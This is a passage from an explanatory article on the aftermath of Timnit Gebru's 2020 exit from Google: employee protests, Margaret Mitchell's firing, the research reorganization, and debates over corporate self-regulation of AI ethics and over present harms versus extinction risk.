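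On the day Gebru lost her job, the National Labor Relations Board accused Google of illegally firing two employees involved in labor organizing. Ozoma saw a pattern in how the company treated people who agitated for change, but the board's case concerned other workers and a different kind of activity. A year later, Reuters' *California probes Google's treatment of Black female workers* reported that the state's civil rights regulator was looking into alleged harassment and discrimination. Its attorneys and analysts had repeatedly interviewed several Black women who had worked at Google. The Verge's *Google reportedly under investigation for how it treats Black female workers* (2021) noted that no charges had been mentioned and that the interviews did not necessarily mean Google would face any. The outcome of the inquiry is unclear. No court or agency appears to have ruled on Gebru's exit.

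### The open letter and Pichai's memo

Google Walkout for Real Change posted the open letter on Medium. The letter accused Google of "unprecedented research censorship" and retaliation. It overstated one point by claiming that executives had told Gebru her "termination was immediate." Kacholia had written that Google was accepting her resignation immediately.

The letter demanded that Dean and the others involved meet the Ethical AI team and explain how they had rejected the paper. It also called on Google to explain the decision to the public and on Google Research to make "an unequivocal commitment to research integrity and academic freedom" (Fortune, 2020). Columbia Journalism Review described the letter as a call for Gebru's reinstatement, but reinstatement was not among its demands.

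More than 200 Google employees and a similar number of outsiders had signed the letter by the evening of December 3. By December 15 it had over 2,600 signatures from employees and 4,300 from others. In February, The Verge put the number of employees who had signed at 2,695. Joy Buolamwini, Gebru's co-author on Gender Shades, said the ouster "severely undermines Google's credibility" in research on AI ethics.

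Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, responded on December 9 with a memo to all staff, quoted in Axios' *Google CEO's memo on AI expert's ouster draws fire*. He wrote that Gebru's departure had "seeded doubts" and led some employees to question their place at Google, and that he wanted to say "how sorry I am for that." He promised a review of what had happened, including how Google could have "led a more respectful process." He also said Google had to answer for the fact that "a prominent Black, female leader with immense talent" had left unhappy.

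Pichai apologized for the effect on other employees, but he did not apologize to Gebru for how the company had treated her. CBS News' *Google CEO Says Company Will Review Abrupt Exit Of AI Scholar* (2020) noted that he called her exit neither a firing nor a resignation. That wording may have been sensible for someone who had just ordered a review, but Dean had told staff a week earlier that she had resigned, and Pichai neither stood by that statement nor withdrew it. Google continued to maintain that she had resigned.

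Gebru said the memo contained "no plans for accountability." She summed up its message as sorry for how things had played out but "not sorry for what we did to her yet." She also objected to the phrase "de-escalation strategies," which she thought portrayed her as an angry Black woman. Ozoma, who had left Pinterest after raising concerns about its treatment of Black employees, told Axios that Pinterest had put out almost the same memo about her.

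### Further demands and resignations

A week after the memo, Gebru's former team asked for more than the open letter had. Eidelson and Bergen (2020), in *Google workers escalate fight over ouster of top A.I. researcher*, describe the list that Hanna sent to Pichai and other officials on December 16. The team wanted Google to remove Kacholia from its reporting chain, because "we have lost trust in her as a leader." It wanted Kacholia and Dean to apologize to Gebru, and Google to offer to bring her back at a higher level. It also asked for training in racial literacy for management and a public commitment to academic integrity. The team wrote that research like theirs had to be able to contest Google's "short-term interests and immediate revenue agendas."

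Nine Democrats in Congress wrote to Pichai to question his commitment to preventing harm from AI. The campaign group No Tech For Tyrants started a petition to boycott Google's recruitment until the company met its demands for racial justice.

Some employees quit over Google's treatment of Gebru, including David Baker, a director who had worked there for 16 years. Vinesh Kannan, an engineer, announced his resignation on February 3, 2021, citing both Gebru and April Curley, a former employee whose account of her termination Google disputed. He said his red line was "retaliation against a teammate" who had spoken up for a cause he shared.

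## Mitchell's firing, the reorganization and the independence of company research

Margaret Mitchell, the remaining leader of Google's Ethical AI team, publicly blamed racism and sexism for Gebru's firing and began gathering evidence of discrimination. Google locked her out of its computer network on January 19, 2021, and fired her on February 19.

### Mitchell's suspension and firing

Google attributed the suspension to an automatic security system. Kahn (2021), in *Google takes action against another outspoken A.I. ethics researcher*, quotes the company's statement that an account had "exfiltrated thousands of files" (copied them out of a protected network) "and shared them with multiple external accounts." *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (Axios, 2021) reports that after firing Mitchell, Google accused her of "multiple violations" of its code of conduct and security policies, including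 taking confidential business documents and "private data of other employees." According to Gizmodo, Google told Reuters that investigators and a review committee had recommended disciplinary action.

Mitchell announced her firing on Twitter, writing "I'm fired." A minute earlier she had tweeted that Gebru's firing "created a domino effect of trauma for me and the rest of the team," and that Google was increasingly punishing them for that trauma. Bloomberg News reported both tweets in *Google fires researcher Meg Mitchell, escalating AI saga*. Mitchell's lawyers said Google had fired her after she raised "concerns of race and gender equity."

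Mitchell had written a script to search for examples of discrimination against Gebru, but accounts differ on where it looked. The first report, Axios' *Scoop* (2021), cited a source who said the script went through "her messages." A day later, AIwire's *Google's AI Ethics Flap Widens* (2021) retold this as scanning "internal files," which suggests a much wider search. In February, Axios wrote of "corporate correspondence," which could mean either. In the most specific account, Simonite's sources inside Google said the script retrieved notes about allegedly discriminatory incidents that Mitchell had kept in her own corporate Gmail account.

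Mitchell most likely searched her own mailbox, since the "internal files" version only paraphrases the Axios report. But this doesn't settle what she copied out of the network. Thousands of files would be a lot for notes alone, but a manager's mailbox is full of attachments, and notes about discrimination would naturally name colleagues, so Google's description could be accurate even if the script searched only her mail. Google's statements did not identify the files or the owners of the external accounts.

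Mitchell belonged to the Alphabet Workers Union, which about 200 employees of Google and its parent company had launched on January 4. The union suspected retaliation. When Google suspended her, the union condemned the investigation as an attack on employees who wanted the company's products to be more ethical, according to Fox Business' *New Google union condemns investigation of AI ethics researcher*.

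Mitchell may have broken the rules and also suffered retaliation. If her account was locked automatically, as Google says, managers probably did not single her out at the start. But people decided the penalty, and somebody who copies files to help a colleague's discrimination complaint deserves more leniency than somebody who copies them for a competitor. It would help to know whether Google had fired other employees who moved similar files for similar reasons, but the company has not published any such comparison.

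### Croak's appointment and the end of the inquiry

The day before it fired Mitchell, Google combined its responsible AI groups, including the Ethical AI team, under Marian Croak, the engineering executive who had asked Gebru for a copy of the Stochastic Parrots paper. Croak's new title was Lead for the Responsible AI Research and Engineering Center of Expertise, according to Engadget's *Google has fired another AI ethics leader*. She was one of Google's most senior Black executives. Grant and Bass (2021) report that a few days after Gebru's exit, Croak had moderated a meeting at which researchers and the Black Googlers Network confronted Dean and Kacholia.

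On February 19, the day Google fired Mitchell, Dean told staff that the internal inquiry into Gebru's exit was over. Google declined to disclose the findings, according to Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021). Dean wrote that the company "should have handled the situation with more sensitivity" and that he was sorry. He acknowledged that Google's behavior had led some female and Black employees to question whether they belonged there. But NDTV noted that he did not apologize directly to Gebru, although her team had asked him to in December.

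He announced changes in three areas, the first being how people leave the company. Human resources staff would review "sensitive" exits, and Google would more than double its employee retention staff, according to a CNN report carried by KTVZ. Such a review might have made a difference in December, because a reviewer could have asked Gebru what she meant and when she intended to leave.

The second change would make diversity a factor in the performance evaluations of vice presidents and more senior executives. Simonite suggests that Dean was quietly conceding Gebru's complaint that nobody held leaders accountable for hiring so few women.

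Dean promised firmer guidance on "Google's research goals and priorities." A Google source told Simonite this meant that projects on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers, product teams and other in-house experts. A few days later, research executives described new procedures that would "assess projects for risk and help scientists navigate reviews," and said they would drop some extra vetting. The Federalist reported the executives' plans in *Google Revamps Research Protocols After Demands From Woke AI Staff* (2021), a hostile retelling of a Reuters report.

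More input and less vetting could be compatible if Google was replacing improvised checks with a formal procedure. That would help with one of Gebru's complaints, since authors would know whom they had to satisfy. It would not address the conflict of interest, because the new guidance gave product teams, whose leaders had reportedly objected to Gebru's paper, a more regular say.

Samy Bengio, who had managed Gebru and Mitchell, the two leaders of the Ethical AI team, left Google that spring, less than six months after Gebru's ouster. He had worked on AI there for 14 years and went on to join Apple. Simonite counts his departure among the repercussions of the affair but does not quote him on his reasons.

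### The response outside Google

FAccT, the conference that had accepted the Stochastic Parrots paper, dropped Google as a sponsor. Luke Stark, who studies the social effects of AI at the University of Western Ontario, turned down a $60,000 Google grant. When he applied in December 2020, he considered the Ethical AI team a "strong example" of what corporate researchers could do.

Sums like these are trivial for a company of Google's size, but its reputation among researchers mattered more. Dean admitted to CNET in May that Google had taken a real "reputational hit" among people interested in AI ethics. The company did not change its plans for large language models, though. At its developer conference that month, it announced that they would play a more central role in its search engine and voice assistant.

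In April, several founding editors of a new AI ethics journal proposed that industry researchers disclose who had vetted their work and how. Gebru had asked Google for much the same information on December 1. The editors also wanted companies to set up whistleblowing channels inside their labs. Disclosure would help readers judge the papers a company had approved, but they would need an insider to speak up about a paper that was never published, so the whistleblowing proposal matters more in a case like Gebru's.

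That November, the Nathan Cummings Foundation, a charity that held Alphabet shares, filed a shareholder proposal for a racial equity audit, an outside assessment of the company's effects on people of color. The foundation cited Gebru's exit and asked whether Google retaliated against minority employees who complained of discrimination.

On December 2, 2021, exactly a year after she lost her job, Gebru launched the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) with money from charitable foundations. She had earlier told Simonite that researchers needed a choice other than "Do I get paid by the DOD [US Department of Defense] or by Google?" Foundations can also withdraw their money, but they don't sell language models. According to Fortune (2022), DAIR studies AI from the perspective of the people and places most likely to be harmed by it. In Time's *Timnit Gebru on Not Waiting for Big Tech to Fix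 AI* (2022), she said that people harmed by technology should be able to "imagine the future that they want."

### Can a company police itself?

The affair became the standard example in an argument against self-regulation. Companies pay for much of the research into the harms of their own products, so they can stop a paper or dismiss its author, and they have a motive to do so when the findings threaten sales. The public therefore can't rely on companies to find and report their own faults. WIRED's *Timnit Gebru's Exit From Google Exposes a Crisis in AI* (2020) made the point about funding within a month of her exit, naming Google, Microsoft, Facebook, Amazon and IBM as the field's main funders.

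Company research can mislead readers even if every published paper is accurate. If a company blocks the most damaging tenth of its papers, readers will underestimate the harm, and they cannot correct for this because they don't know how many papers are missing. Simonite points out that independent experts already distrust research on pollution or toxicity paid for by chemical and mining companies. In AI, however, corporate researchers were at the center of the field.

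Google's treatment of the paper is excellent evidence that a company can stop such research. It is weaker evidence about motive, because nobody outside Google knows who objected first or why. Google certainly had a lot at stake. Schwab (2021) reports in *Timnit Gebru's ouster shows how Big Tech dominates AI ethics* that language models were by then involved in almost every English query on Google. The argument still holds if there is some doubt about motive, since a company that stops a paper for bad reasons other than money also leaves the public less informed.

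Some critics go further and accuse companies of ethics washing, or talking about ethics and employing ethicists to look responsible without changing their conduct. Stark told Simonite that the big technology companies had embraced AI ethics to "steal a march on regulators and public criticism." In October 2019, for example, a reporter asked Dean whether BERT would learn sexist patterns of language. Dean replied that Google checked for such problems in its products and research, and cited the work of people like Mitchell and Gebru. Thirteen months later, Google ordered Gebru to withdraw a paper that dealt with the same problem.

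Google clearly got some public credit from the team's work. But ethics washing also means that conduct stays the same, and the team had helped to change Gmail and Google's face-recognition service, so the charge is weak for this period. The team did this with little support, and Mitchell sometimes wrote the code for product teams herself because Google did not regularly assign engineers to such work. The charge is more convincing for the period after Gebru and Mitchell left, if Google kept citing a research program from which it had removed the most troublesome critics.

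Google replied that it still had hundreds of people working on responsible AI and would expand those teams. It portrayed Gebru and Mitchell's group as a small and fairly unimportant part of that work. This reply addressed how much the company spent, but the critics were complaining about independence. The other groups had closer ties to the business, so a larger program could easily be more obedient. One person who had worked on product changes with the two women said the most critical voices were the ones "where I have learned the most."

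Mitchell had seen the connection between the paper and self-regulation before the company did. While trying to save the paper, she told executives that publishing it would strengthen the case that Google could police itself. This was good advice, because publishing a mild survey of known problems under Google's name would have been an easy way to show that the company tolerated criticism.

The one real advantage of in-house research is access to the companies' data and computing power, which few universities can match. It took Google's own researchers, for instance, to correct the inflated emissions estimate in the Stochastic Parrots paper. Jobs in AI ethics are also scarcer outside the big companies and pay much less. If the companies closed their ethics teams, outsiders could not replace all of their work.

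In December 2020 Gebru told MIT Technology Review (2020) that she hoped AI ethics researchers could keep working in companies, but only with labor and whistleblower protections and more outside oversight. Without these, she thought, they would risk serving as a fig leaf. She had also suggested that a union might shield AI researchers from retaliation, according to VentureBeat. Mitchell belonged to a union and Google fired her anyway, which shows a limit of that idea. But the union was new and represented a small fraction of the staff, so her case is a poor test of what strong legal protection could do.

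Over the following months, she grew more pessimistic about working inside companies. A friend had once warned her that Google was impossible to change, and she had argued that she could nudge it a little. By June 2021 she agreed with the friend. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a researcher at the Mozilla Foundation whom Gebru had welcomed into the field, concluded that "true accountability needs to come from the outside." It seems right that final authority should sit outside the company, but outside regulators will need information that only insiders have, which is a good reason to protect insiders as well.

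### Present harms and extinction risk

The affair also became part of a dispute among people who worry about AI. Some stress harms that are already happening, such as discrimination, pollution and exploitative labor, while others stress existential risk, the possibility that AI will one day cause human extinction or something comparably bad.

In 2016, years before the paper, Gebru wrote on Facebook that she was not worried about machines taking over the world but about "groupthink, insularity, and arrogance in the AI community." In an interview with Duran (2026), *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, she recalled asking Elon Musk in 2015 why he worried about AI when climate change was the existential risk. By her account, Musk answered that climate change would not kill everyone, while AI could.

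In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The letter cited the Stochastic Parrots paper in support, but the paper's four listed authors, including Gebru and Mitchell, objected. They wanted regulators to focus on what companies were already doing with the technology and thought the letter distracted from this by dwelling on imagined powerful minds.

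Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, left Google that May to speak freely about the technology's dangers. CNN asked him about Gebru and other earlier critics. He replied that their concerns were less existentially serious than the prospect of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over. He added that it was easier to voice concerns after leaving the company.

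Hinton was ranking the dangers by their worst outcome, which puts extinction first. That is no reason to suppress a paper about the lesser harms. His remark about leaving supports Gebru's side of the argument about company research, because he too had decided that he could not speak freely while working at Google.

That month Gebru compared AI to a gold rush in which "the people making money are not the ones in the midst of it" (Pringle, 2023, *Ousted Google ethics executive sees A.I. as a 'gold rush'*). By 2026 she was criticizing extinction warnings as well as the companies. That year she won a Right Livelihood Award, often called the "alternative Nobel." On September 29, President Trump and leading AI executives signed voluntary safety standards (Goodman, 2026, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*). Two days later Gebru told Democracy Now! that the claims of existential risk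 were overblown and that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture," in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it (*The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight*, 2026). She said executives were marketing "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent while lobbying to regulate themselves.

She told Duran that the warnings were a coded way of saying that AI will bring utopia if the right people control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does. She linked this rhetoric to the companies' planned stock market listings and the defense contracts they wanted.

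Gebru's history gives her good reason to criticize voluntary standards that the companies sign themselves. Her case against the extinction warnings is weaker. Executives may profit from a warning that is still true, just as Google had a commercial interest in finding fault with her paper and could still have been right about its treatment of energy. Calling the systems unreliable doesn't help her case much either, because the models of 2026 are far more capable than those she wrote about in 2020, and unpredictable failures make a powerful system dangerous in a different way.

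The two camps agree more about self-regulation than about the risks themselves. If a company will stop a survey paper on biased training data and electricity use, people who fear human extinction from AI have little reason to assume it would publish evidence of something much worse.

Gebru's memoir, *Deep Unlearning*, is due in the United States on February 16, 2027, and Verso's page for the book lists a British edition for March 2. The description on the American publisher Simon & Schuster's page simplifies the story. It says that Google fired her "for raising the alarm about bias" and omits the dispute over the review, the email to the women's list and her conditional offer to leave.
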